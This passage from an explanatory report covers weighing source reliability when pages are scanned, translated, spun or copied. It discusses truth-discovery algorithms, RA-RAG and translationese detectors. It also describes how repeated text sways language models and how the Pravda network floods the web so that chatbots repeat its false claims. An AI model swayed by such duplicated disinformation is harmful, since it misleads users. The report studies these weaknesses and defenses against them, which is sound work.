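If damage has a 1% chance of turning "no bridge opened" into "a bridge opened", and the author is again right 95% of the time, the ratio for "a bridge opened" against "no bridge opened" is about 16, close to the 19 of a perfect copy. If the last digit of the year has a 50% chance of being wrong, the ratio for the stated year against any other year in that decade falls from 171 to 8. A single quality score for the whole page would give the event too little weight or the year too much, and probably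 both. Vaguer claims are also safer, because "in the 1890s" is still correct if only the last digit is wrong.

However, an error in one detail can make others wrong. "Harlow Boat" is odd enough to make a reader look again. But if the translation had turned Harlow Ferry into the name of another real town, every detail in the sentence would be about the wrong bridge, even if each one had been copied correctly. A name that identifies the subject therefore needs checking before the facts attached to it.

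There is some evidence that people judge better when they consider each piece of evidence separately. Schum and Martin had 20 people assess testimony from invented court cases, sometimes as a whole and sometimes piece by piece. On 57 of the 120 occasions when a second witness contradicted the first, people judging the testimony as a whole either ignored the second witness or counted the contradiction as agreement. When the same people judged the separate probabilities and the researchers combined them by formula, the contradictions counted against the first witness, as they should.

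### What a visible error teaches

The scanning error "Tbe" is a reason to expect others. How many depends on what the reader already knew about such scans. Suppose the reader expects 5% of details to be wrong, about as firmly as if they had checked 20 details and found one error. They then check ten details on the new page and find two errors. The combined record is three errors in 30, so the estimate of e doubles to 10%. For the last digit of a year, the likelihood ratio drops from 84 to 53. Ten details without an error would have raised it to about 100, and the page remains useful in both cases.

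Visible errors in a copy should mainly reduce trust in details that are prone to the same kind of error. A scanner that misreads letters probably misreads digits too. Clumsy grammar in a translation is a reason to doubt its account of who did what to whom, but less reason to doubt a phone number.

A scanning error is almost no evidence about r, because the author didn't make it. Spun text can be an exception, because somebody who rewords an article to hide that they copied it has shown that they are willing to mislead readers, and may also have added claims of their own. Schum and Martin make the general point that a witness's behavior can be evidence in addition to what the witness says. The original article may still be sound. Spinning mainly weakens the assumption that a careful author is responsible for every sentence, so it should count most against claims that a reader can't trace to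 an original.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried to separate the two kinds of error across much of the web. They wanted to rate web pages by how many of their facts were right, rather than by how many other pages linked to them. They used 16 automatic extraction systems to turn text into short statements such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". By July 2014 the systems had produced 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages.

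Many of the statements were wrong, mostly because the software had misread the page. The team had found in an earlier study that such extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. Anyone who ignored the difference would blame accurate sites for mistakes Google's software had made.

The worked example has eight pages and five extraction systems. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Some of the systems are poor, so together the five extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, an apparent tie. The method breaks the tie in three steps.

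1. It estimates what each page really states, giving more weight to systems with a good record. The Kenyan nationality that a poor system "found" on an American page nearly disappears here.
2. It estimates which value is true, giving more weight to pages with a good record. Each page's vote is the logarithm of ks/(1 − s), the same ratio as above, with the page's accuracy in place of s.
3. It uses those results to revise the records of the pages and the systems, and repeats the process until the numbers settle.

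If every page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page's vote has a natural-log weight of 2.7. Four votes for "USA" against two for a single other answer give "USA" a probability of 99.5%.

The method reduces a page's vote in proportion to the chance that the software misread the page. Dong and colleagues call this a simple approximation, and it worked better than ignoring the chance of error. But it gives doubtful readings too much weight. In the bridge example, a 20% chance of a misreading would cut the ratio from 171 to 61 under this method, whereas the exact answer is 29.

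The scores identified good sites that few people linked to. The team checked 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 ranked in the upper half of the scale on PageRank, Google's measure based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

Separating the two kinds of error reduced the method's average squared error from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting with facts from Freebase, a large public database, helped more, bringing it down to 0.054. That gain may be partly overstated, because the team also used Freebase to grade the results. Still, it suggests that having a set of known answers helps at least as much as using a more sophisticated model.

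For an assistant, the closest parallel is the conversion of a page to plain text. If the converter runs two newspaper columns together, the newspaper isn't at fault. Damage from before the conversion is harder to separate from the author's own mistakes. Dong and colleagues could spot misreadings because several systems had read the same page. If a site has published one bad translation that gives the wrong year, every system will read that year correctly, and the method will lower the site's score. The lower score is a fair judgement of the site, but it isn't evidence about the original author.

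### When nobody knows e or r

The formula needs numbers that readers seldom have, and checking facts on a page doesn't supply them separately. A reader who finds that 76% of an archive's dates are right can't tell whether the clerks were careless or the scanner was poor. The reader can still decide how far to trust the next date, because the formula uses only s. But the cause of the errors matters when deciding what to do about the doubt, since a better scan fixes a copying error but not a clerk's mistake.

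Some recent retrieval systems use guessed values for reliability. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that multiplies each document's relevance score by a fixed number for its type. Peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. The paper states that these values are assumptions about health information and don't come from data. Unknown sources get 0.35, less than the 0.40 for user-generated content. The score has no separate term for copying errors, but a government report could still lose more than half its score if a bad scan garbled the heading that identified it.

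Another approach is to learn from results. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises a source's score when users' feedback shows that it contributed to correct answers and lowers it after errors. This is better than guessing if the users know the right answers. A second score tracks how much the model uses the source's documents. But neither score separates the author's errors from copying errors, so a reliable archive with bad scans would look unreliable.

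A reader could also try to judge a source by how believable its claims are. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a report of something that seemed only 10% likely cuts the chance that the instrument is reliable from 50% to 17%. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) tested how well this works by simulating readers who received ten reports on one claim from a single source and revised their trust after each. They tested sources ranging from always right to always wrong, using both Bovens and Hartmann's model and a more flexible one by the philosopher Erik Olsson.

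Readers with no other information about the claim did hardly any better than readers who never changed their trust. They also could not recognize a source that was always wrong, because its reports agreed with one another as well as honest ones would. Consistent copying errors pose the same problem. If a translator makes every sum on a page ten times too small, the page will still look coherent. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem without a record of past accuracy.

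The best remedy is to test the copy on facts the reader already knows. A page about the bridge may also mention a coronation or an election whose date is easy to look up. Bovens and Hartmann compare this to checking an archaeological dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives random answers. If the instrument starts with a 50% chance of being reliable and a random answer would get a digit right one time in ten, one correct answer raises the chance that it is reliable to 91%, and two raise it to 99%.

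Those figures are too optimistic for a damaged document, because they depend on the assumption that a source is either perfect or useless. For the reader who expected one error in 20 details, two correct dates lower the estimate of e only from 5% to 4.5%. A useful check on a bad scan therefore needs a dozen or more known details, ideally of the same type as the one in question. A short page may not have that many. Dong and colleagues' software found fewer than five statements on 74% of web addresses, so they pooled pages from the same site. An assistant could likewise pool pages from the same scanning project or translation tool, if it can identify the project or tool.

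If no such record exists, a reader can still try a range of values. Suppose the author is right between 90% and 99% of the time, and copying changes between 2% and 30% of such details. With nine possible wrong values, the likelihood ratio is between 16 and 293. Even a ratio of 16 raises a 50% probability to 94%, so the uncertainty about e and r may not matter much. With only one possible wrong value, such as "billion" for "million", the ratio is between 1.9 and 33, and a 50% probability could rise to anywhere from 66% to 97%. In that case the reader needs to find out how good the copy is, or look for another copy.

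## When several copies agree, how many sources are there?

Suppose three websites report that the bridge at "Harlow Feny" opened in 1898, and a fourth, which spells the name correctly as Harlow Ferry, gives 1893. Probably one bad scan produced "Feny" and the other two sites copied it. Scanning software can misread "rr" as "n", but the same error is unlikely to have happened separately on three sites. If so, 1898 has one source rather than three, the same number as 1893.

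### Why independent reports multiply

Two reports are independent if, once you know the true year, reading one doesn't help you predict the other. Bayes' rule then applies once for each report, so the likelihood ratios multiply. The damaged page in the last section had a 95% reliable author, a 20% copying error rate and nine possible wrong digits, which gave a likelihood ratio of 28.7. If all four pages about the bridge were like that and independent, the page for 1893 would cancel one of the three for 1898, and the remaining two would leave odds of about 820 to 1 for 1898.

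If two of the three pages are exact copies of the third, the odds are even. The copies would have shown 1898 whether or not it was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

There is also a case in between. Several libraries may scan the same report separately, so that the scanning errors are independent but the author's errors are not. With r, e and k as before, m scans that all show the same value have a combined ratio of:

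[r(1 − e)^m + (1 − r)(e/k)^m] / [q(1 − e)^m + (1 − q)(e/k)^m], where q = (1 − r)/k

Here q is the chance that the author wrote that particular wrong value. The table compares the three cases.

| Pages that agree | Exact copies of one damaged page | Separate scans of one original | Separate authors and separate scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 29 | 150 | 820 |
| 3 | 29 | 170 | 23,600 |

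A second scan of the same report is worth having because two scanners rarely make the same random mistake. But no number of scans can raise the ratio above 171, the figure for a perfect copy, because they all depend on one author.

These figures assume that the errors are random. But a smudge on the original page may cause the same error in every scan. Two sites that run the same Chinese report through the same translation program may both print a sum ten times too small, even if neither copied the other. Before multiplying ratios, a reader therefore needs to ask whether the pages could contain errors with the same cause.

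False reports spread by copying. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

### How textual critics count manuscripts

Editors of ancient texts often have hundreds of copies and no original. Since the 19th century many have used a method associated with the German scholar Karl Lachmann, which groups manuscripts by the mistakes they share. In outline, an editor works as follows.

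1. Compare the copies and note every place where they differ.
2. Decide which of the differing readings are errors.
3. Group the copies that share errors which two scribes would be unlikely to make separately.
4. Draw a family tree of the groups, and weigh its branches instead of counting copies.

Only shared errors are useful for grouping copies. The University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains that copies that share only correct readings need not be closely related, because each could have inherited those readings from the common ancestor of all the copies.

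Suppose scanners misread "Ferry" as "Feny" once in a hundred times. If one page has "Feny", a separate scan has a 1% chance of showing it too, while a direct copy is almost certain to. The shared error is about 100 times more likely if one page is a copy of the other, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. If one scan in three made the error, the ratio would be only about 3. When both pages have the correct "Ferry", the ratio is close to 1, because separate scans usually get the word right too.

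A family tree can also change the result of a count. Suppose one of the three "Feny" pages gives 1893, like the page with the correct name, so two pages support each date. If the scan behind the "Feny" pages had 1893, a single later slip explains the two pages with 1898. If it had 1898, one of its copies must have changed the year to 1893 and matched an unrelated page by chance. The first explanation is much more likely, so 1893 is the better reading. Brooke Westcott and Fenton Hort, who edited the Greek New Testament in 1881, gave the general rule that a reading should be judged by the quality of its witnesses, not their number.

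The method has two well-known weaknesses, and both apply to the web. First, a scribe who consulted two manuscripts may have mixed their readings, so the copies no longer fit a clean family tree. The classicist Paul Maas thought there was no remedy for this. A language model mixes sources in the same way when it merges five pages into one article. Second, careful scribes leave few errors for copies to share, so an editor who finds no link between two good copies can't conclude that they are independent.

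### Detecting copies by computer

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns the same idea into an algorithm. In its example, five websites list the employers of five computer scientists. One site is right about everybody. Two others copy from a poor site, and one of these adds mistakes of its own. A majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong.

The algorithm compares websites in pairs. Let ε be the chance that a site gets an entry wrong, n the number of possible wrong values and c the share of entries that a copier copies. Two independent sites give the same wrong value with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is:

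εc + (1 − c)ε²/n

With the settings Dong and colleagues used on real data (ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8), two sites are 400 times more likely to share an error if one copies from the other than if they are independent. They are only 1.2 times more likely to share a correct value, and one-fifth as likely to disagree. One shared error and two disagreements therefore give a likelihood ratio of 16 in favor of copying, which would raise the probability of copying between the two sites from 20% to 80%.

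The algorithm then reduces the votes of probable copiers. Suppose three sites agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being related, and copiers copy 80% of their entries. The first site counts as one vote, the second as 0.68 and the third as 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes instead of three. A copier keeps part of its vote because some of its entries may have been collected independently. The fuller version also gives votes the same logarithmic weights as Knowledge-Based Trust. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so this is the calculation for independent reports with a discount for copying.

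The algorithm needs to know which values are wrong to find shared errors, but it also needs to find shared errors to determine which values are wrong. It therefore starts with a guess and repeats the calculation. In the example, it first gives the two best sites an 87% chance of being related, because they agree on three scientists. Once it identifies those three entries as correct, the figure drops to 18%. The figures for the poor site and its copiers stay at 97% or more, and the vote then gets four scientists right. Taking the sites' accuracy into account corrects the fifth.

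For a test on real data, the team used 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked the author lists of 100 books against their covers. A plain majority vote was right for 71% of the books. Weighting shops by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, discounting copies alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Treating similar author lists as partial agreement added two more percentage points. Being copied was no sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58% of the books.

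Weighting sources by accuracy can do worse than a plain vote if nobody checks for copying. Dong and colleagues found this in a simulated collection of websites, most of which were copiers. A site with many copies wins votes, so it looks accurate and its weight increases.

Copiers can also evade detection. In another simulation, 1,000 sites that took everything from one false source couldn't overturn a true value backed by 25 ordinary sites. But when each copier took only half of its other entries from the false source and filled in the rest at random, six copiers were enough. Spun text might have a similar effect if the rewording changes facts at random, because each version would then contain different errors.

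*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copy detection becomes ineffective when sites copy from a good source. Such copies share few errors that would reveal the copying, which is also why careful manuscripts are hard to trace. Missing these copies does little harm while the source is right, but when it makes one of its rare mistakes, a dozen sites that appear independent will seem to confirm it.

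Machine translation can cause the opposite mistake. Two sites that use the same translation program will share errors even if they started from independent articles. One version of the algorithm partly allows for this by treating common wrong values as weaker evidence of copying. An assistant should perhaps count the two sites as one source for a sum of money, because the program could have corrupted both figures, but they may still be two sources for the claim that the company made a profit.

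### RA-RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies cross-checking to language models. Its system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate and estimates how reliable each source is before anyone uses the system.

1. The developers prepare a set of factual questions that the documents should answer. In the main tests there were 200.
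2. For each question, a language model answers once per source, using only that source's documents. It answers "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant.
3. A filter replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know". Without it, the model often answers from memory, and a poor source gets the credit.
4. Another program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".
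5. The sources vote, at first with equal weights. A source's reliability is the share of its answers, leaving out "I don't know", that match the winning answer.
6. The system turns reliability into a voting weight by multiplying it by the number of sources and subtracting one. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and 0.1 gives a weight just below zero. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until the weights settle.

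RA-RAG goes down the list of sources from the most reliable and stops once four have given a relevant answer. It then takes a vote among those answers, weighted by each source's estimated reliability. In one example, two sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018 and a third dated it to November 2017. An unweighted vote picked 2018. RA-RAG correctly picked 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89.

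The hardest test used nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. The results below are for Llama 3 8B answering questions from a standard set.

| Method | 1 bad source of 9 | 5 bad sources of 9 | 7 bad sources of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61% | 41% | 29% |
| Plain majority vote | 74% | 56% | 33% |
| RA-RAG | 74% | 67% | 56% |
| Weighted vote with true reliabilities | 75% | 67% | 56% |

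RA-RAG did almost as well as a system given the sources' true reliabilities. With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o mini, stopping at four sources cut the text processed by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78% to 77%. Hwang and colleagues estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checks.

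However, in the main tests of RA-RAG, Hwang and colleagues generated each source separately, so none copied another. When a source was wrong, its answer was chosen at random from nine wrong ones. Bad sources therefore seldom agreed, which is why RA-RAG could find the right answer even when seven out of nine sources were bad.

Copying would remove that protection. Suppose four independent sources are right 90% of the time, and five websites all carry the text of one source that is right 10% of the time. If every source answers every question, the five copies win every vote in the first round. RA-RAG then rates the copies as 100% reliable, because they always match the winning answer, and rates the good sources at about 10%. Each copy gets a weight of 8, and each good source gets a weight just below zero. The final answers are right about 10% of the time, compared with 67% when five bad sources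 made their mistakes independently.

Dong and colleagues found the same failure in their simulation. Grouping the sources by shared errors should help, and RA-RAG already collects the answers needed for that. The grouping would have to happen before the first vote, because afterwards the copied errors count as correct answers.

### How models respond to repetition

Most assistants put the retrieved passages into one prompt and leave the model to resolve any conflict, without a voting system like RA-RAG's. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models resolve such conflicts. The models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

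The researchers made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, with both versions plausible. The model had to choose between the two values. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources, which were a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. They showed each pair in both orders because many models favor one position.

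All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual, and government ranked first overall. Every model tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference. Nothing in the tables settled the question, but most models still chose an answer in the majority of cases when they could have replied that there was none.

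Repetition reversed the preference for government. The researchers set a government table against social media users in three ways.

| What the model saw against one government table | Average shift | Source preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The rival table twice, from two different users | 34 points | Social media |
| The rival table once, with both users named above it | 6 points | Government |
| The rival table twice, from the same user | 30 points | Social media |

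Repeated text influenced the models much more than the number of sources did. Naming a second user had little effect, even though it adds a source. Printing one user's table again adds no evidence, but it had nearly as much effect as adding a second user with a separate table. A repeated table with no source also outweighed a single table with a source.

The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

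Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, on 1,500 pairs so that its answer probabilities when a table appeared twice would match the original model's when the table appeared once. In the test of a government source against an unnamed one, this training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. Against social media users, the effect fell by 78.3%. The training had used only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

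These results come from exact duplicates of short English tables, and the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Leading models that reason first may do better. Real copies are harder to recognize, because spinning or translation changes their wording. A model that ignored every repeated claim would make a different mistake, because two independent reports that give the same year are stronger evidence than one.

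### One network in 46 languages

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish the same kinds of story in many languages. The Daily Declaration (2025) reports at least 150 domains in 46 languages, aimed at 49 countries. According to Mezha, the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, counted 182 domains and subdomains. The sites are awkward to use, which the American Sunlight Project takes as a sign that they target algorithms rather than human readers.

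Software that removes duplicates by matching words would miss most of these copies, because a Polish version and a Spanish one share few words. Multilingual embeddings, which were used to pair translations in Thompson and colleagues' data, could group the copies. An assistant should then treat a story that appears on 40 of these sites as one report from a source with a poor record.

The best-known measurement comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). Ridl adds that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of cases and declined to answer in 18%, and that 56 of the 450 answers linked to a site in the network.

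Every question concerned a claim that NewsGuard already knew to be false, so the 33% does not measure how often ordinary answers contain Russian disinformation. The audit is also weak evidence about where the chatbots got the claims. About 150 answers repeated a falsehood, so at least 90 of those included no link to the network. Some of the claims, such as the story of secret US biological laboratories in Ukraine, are old Kremlin themes that could have come from many sources.

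Ridl reports that researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern tested four chatbots in autumn 2025 and found less cause for alarm. They suggest that the main risk may be the uneven quality of information online more than deliberate manipulation. On this view, a chatbot uses a Pravda site when little else covers the subject, and the remedy is to publish more trustworthy material on neglected topics. The researchers describe their audit as preliminary and narrow.

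The two explanations call for different defenses. If the number of copies sways chatbots, grouping the copies should help. If chatbots use these sites because they find nothing else, grouping 40 copies into one source still leaves them with only that source, and the chatbot needs to say that it found no reliable account. Both audits date from 2025, so neither shows how often chatbots in late 2026 repeat the network's claims.

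News coverage of the network has the same counting problem. Meduza (2025), Mezha and The Daily Declaration all say that it publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, but The Daily Declaration traces the figure to a single study by the American Sunlight Project, which said its estimate was probably too low.

Ridl also shares an error with Schuster and colleagues. Both date NewsGuard's audit to 2024, although Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported it as new in March 2025. A textual critic would consider whether the two wrong dates have a common origin. The shared date is much weaker evidence of copying than "Harlow Feny", though, because the audit discusses articles from 2024 and two writers could easily have made the mistake separately.

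## Can a model tell that a text has been translated, spun or garbled?

An assistant that knew a page was a machine translation would know which errors to expect. It could doubt a sum of money translated from Chinese, still trust the phone number, and look for the original. Software can recognize some of these pages, mostly when the text is long or the tool that altered it was crude. Finding the wrong details is harder, and most methods compare the copy with the original, which an assistant often doesn't have.

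### Traces that translation leaves

Translationese means the statistical traces that translation leaves in a text. The term is usually credited to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Most of these traces aren't errors. A translator who follows the source closely uses certain common words slightly more or less often than someone writing freely, so every sentence can look correct.

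*Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (Lai, Ploeger and colleagues, 2024) reports that Baroni and Bernardini showed in 2005 that a computer could tell original texts from human translations. In 2015 Volansky and colleagues measured how much each kind of trace helps, and *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) lists their results. Average sentence length alone gave 65% accuracy, variety of vocabulary 72%, punctuation 81%, and the frequencies of function words, such as "the", "of" and "also", 96%. Function words also appear in texts on any subject, so a classifier that relies on them is less likely to learn to recognize topics instead of translations.

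Valentini and colleagues built a classifier of this type. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and labels a passage as translated if the total is high enough. In German, frequent use of *auch* ("also") was the strongest sign of an original, while *äußerst* ("extremely") pointed to a translation. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on European Parliament speeches in German, Spanish, Greek and English, and 89–97% of the time on a smaller collection limited to confirmed native speakers.

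Those passages were about 2,000 tokens long, which is long enough to contain hundreds of function words. A sentence has only a handful, so a short excerpt provides little data for the method.

A more recent approach measures degrees of translationese. *Translationese-index* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a likelihood ratio, as in the earlier calculations about the bridge, to compare the claim that a translation is literal with the claim that it is idiomatic.

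1. A large model translates English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically.
2. The researchers train one small model on the literal versions and another on the idiomatic ones.
3. Each small model calculates how probable a new translation is, given its English source. The index is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

index = log [P_literal(translation | source) / P_idiomatic(translation | source)]

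The subject and the translator's personal style affect both probabilities similarly, so their effects mostly cancel out. After training on translations of *Oliver Twist* alone, the index separated literal from idiomatic versions of that novel with 96% accuracy. On modern texts translated by a different model, it still reached 91%, while a conventional classifier fell from 95% to 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the cutoff that worked best on each test set.

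On ordinary translations, produced without instructions to be literal or idiomatic, the index correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.42). It barely correlated with standard measures of translation quality, so a high score is little reason to doubt a translation's facts.

### Human or machine?

An assistant also needs to know whether a professional or a program translated a text, because they make different mistakes. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested whether models can tell the difference. They first showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 single passages without the source text and asked whether a person or a machine had translated each one.

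The figures in the table are averages across the three models. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which gives the likelihood ratio of a "machine" verdict.

| Text | Human translations called machine | Machine translations called machine | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU laws | 28% | 20% | 0.7 |
| English, medical | 12% | 16% | 1.3 |
| English, conversational | 19% | 22% | 1.1 |
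| Spanish, EU laws | 14% | 58% | 4.2 |
| Spanish, medical | 19% | 58% | 3.0 |
| Afrikaans, general | 20% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 20% | 27% | 1.4 |
| Swahili, general | 25% | 22% | 0.9 |
| Swahili, conversational | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |

Yemanberhan and colleagues describe the models as reliable on human translations and poor on machine ones, but a model that labels most texts "human" will get most human translations right even if it can't tell the difference. In English the models' answers were nearly useless, and on EU laws they classified human translations as machine translations more often than they did actual machine translations. Spanish was the only language in which the answers were useful on every kind of text, and adding six labeled examples to the prompt cut the detection rate there from about 60% to 35%.

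With examples in the prompt, the models flagged about 45% of the lowest-quality machine translations and 16% of the best. All three models date from 2025. Newer ones may be better at detecting translations, but machine translation has improved too.

Smaller models trained for the task did better when given enough text. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained two on EU laws and tested them on other material. One, XLM-R, flagged about 69% of machine-translated sentences in English medical text, but its overall accuracy of 51%, with human and machine translations weighted equally, implies that it also flagged about two-thirds of the human translations. On passages of up to 300 tokens, it flagged 96% of the machine translations and roughly a quarter of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Longer passages usually helped, though XLM-R got worse with them on the English laws.

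The trained models also missed more of the output from translation systems that weren't used in their training, by 6 to 12 percentage points. In Afrikaans and Swahili, the study tested the models only on systems that were used in training. Their accuracy on longer passages in those languages ranged from 62% to 97%, and it would probably be lower on a new system.

Even a fairly good detector of machine translation barely changes how much an assistant should trust most details. Suppose a machine made one in ten of the translations the assistant reads. If the detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, a flagged translation has about a 30% chance of being machine-made. Suppose also that machines change the last digit of a year 5% of the time and human translators 1%. For an author who is right 95% of the time, the flag lowers the likelihood ratio in favor of the year shown from about 133 to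 118, which hardly matters. The flag matters more for "million" against "billion". If machines confuse the two 20% of the time and people 1%, the ratio falls from 12 to 8. In both cases the assistant still doesn't know whether this particular figure is wrong.

### The round-trip test

Translation programs tend to reuse the same wording, so translating a text into another language and back should change it less if it was already machine-translated than if a person wrote it. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (2019) uses this as a test, measuring the overlap between a text and its round-trip version with BLEU, a score based on shared words and short phrases. Machine-translated text overlapped more with its round-trip version than human text did, and the overlap grew with each further pass through the translator. This fits the French experiment described earlier, in which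 the wording stopped changing after a couple of cycles.

A text translated by one program may still change when a different program translates it. A 2021 version of the test, described by Yemanberhan and colleagues, therefore compares a text with copies that one or more programs have translated into another language and back. This version works better on text from unfamiliar systems, but the detector needs access to those programs, and researchers have tried it mainly on languages with plenty of text. The test should also work less well on systems whose output keeps changing when retranslated, as some did in Kopanov and Atanasova's study.

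The test cannot check facts. If a mistranslated page says that the bridge opened in 1898, a further round trip will probably return 1898 whether or not the year is correct, because the program only has to copy the number.

### Tortured phrases

Older spinning software leaves much plainer marks. In 2021 *Tortured phrases*, a paper by Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov, gave that name to strange substitutes for established terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The Problematic Paper Screener, a tool built on this idea, now lists more than 8,000 such phrases as possible signs of plagiarism.

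Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases* describes a 2022 paper on coronary arteries that turned "heart failure" into "cardiovascular breakdown" and "magnetic" resonance into "attractive" resonance. Its publisher, Sage, retracted it and said such phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that they come from simple synonym-swapping websites. He and his colleagues could reproduce the phrases with the program Spinbot but not with language models, and the paper came out months before ChatGPT. Sage corrected its notice. The mistake was easy to make, since the 2021 paper had itself started from the hypothesis that advanced language models were responsible, although it also noted the free rewriting sites.

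A phrase like "attractive resonance" is very strong evidence of spinning, because hardly anyone would write it on purpose. Finding no such phrases is only weak evidence against spinning, because the screener detects only the phrases on its list, and a page that a language model has reworded may contain none.

These phrases also show where the damage is, which is unusual. A reader who knows the field can turn "attractive resonance" back into the right term, but can only guess at "treatment of weakness", from the same paper. Retraction Watch suggests that "weakness" was originally "anemia". Numbers are probably safer in this kind of text, because a thesaurus has no synonyms for a number like 1893.

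### False alarms

Translationese detectors also flag text that nobody translated. Valentini and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write parliamentary speeches directly in German. Their classifier labeled 60.2% of Gemini's passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish the figures were 57% and 35%. The models may work partly in English internally, or they may have learned from training data full of translations, but the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

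Language models now help write many web pages, so a translationese flag on a recent page may mean only that a model helped write it. In that case, there may be no foreign-language original for the assistant to find.

Detectors may also mistake second-language writing for translation. Part of translationese is interference, in which patterns from the source language show up in the translation, and second-language writers also carry over patterns from their first language. A classifier that counts *auch* can't separate the two kinds of text if both use the word less often than native speakers do. But none of these studies tested detectors on second-language writers, so they don't show how often this mistake happens or how much more often it happens than with native speakers.

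Cabanac says that authors often defend tortured phrases as the stylistic preferences of particular regions and researchers. That defense is hard to believe for "attractive resonance", but it would be fair for an odd preposition.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. If it only double-checks the details that translation tends to damage, an engineer's report written in a second language keeps almost all its weight as evidence. But discounting the whole page will give too little weight to people writing about their own region in a second language, and theirs may be the only account.

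### Checking a translation against its source

Quality estimation looks for errors instead of traces. A typical system learns from translations that people have scored or marked up. Given a source text and its translation, it returns a score or marks the words that are probably wrong. Software could label each passage with its score for an assistant, but a single score doesn't show whether the problem is awkward style or a wrong drug dose.

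Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) try to make the check more specific by asking questions. Their method, AskQE, is for an English speaker who must decide whether to send out a translation they can't read.

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source and writes questions about them, between three and four per passage on average.
2. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
3. The model answers every question twice, once from the source and once from the text that came back.
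4. The software compares the answers. The more they differ, the lower the score.

One question about the Harlow Ferry bridge might be "When did it open?" If the source gives 1893 and the returned text gives 1898, the user knows which detail to check.

Ki and colleagues tested AskQE on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. They simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on its score. AskQE led to the right decision 75.75% of the time, compared with 69% for a simpler back-translation score and 60–64% for two established quality-estimation systems.

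That lead may not mean much, because accepting every translation would probably have done almost as well as AskQE. Ki and colleagues also tried a rule that rejected a translation only when at least about five answers differed. Few passages can have had that many questions, so the rule must have accepted nearly everything, yet it was right 74.19% of the time. The average scores for harmless and critical errors were also close, at 0.74 and 0.69 out of 1. AskQE did better on errors the researchers had planted, but it had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

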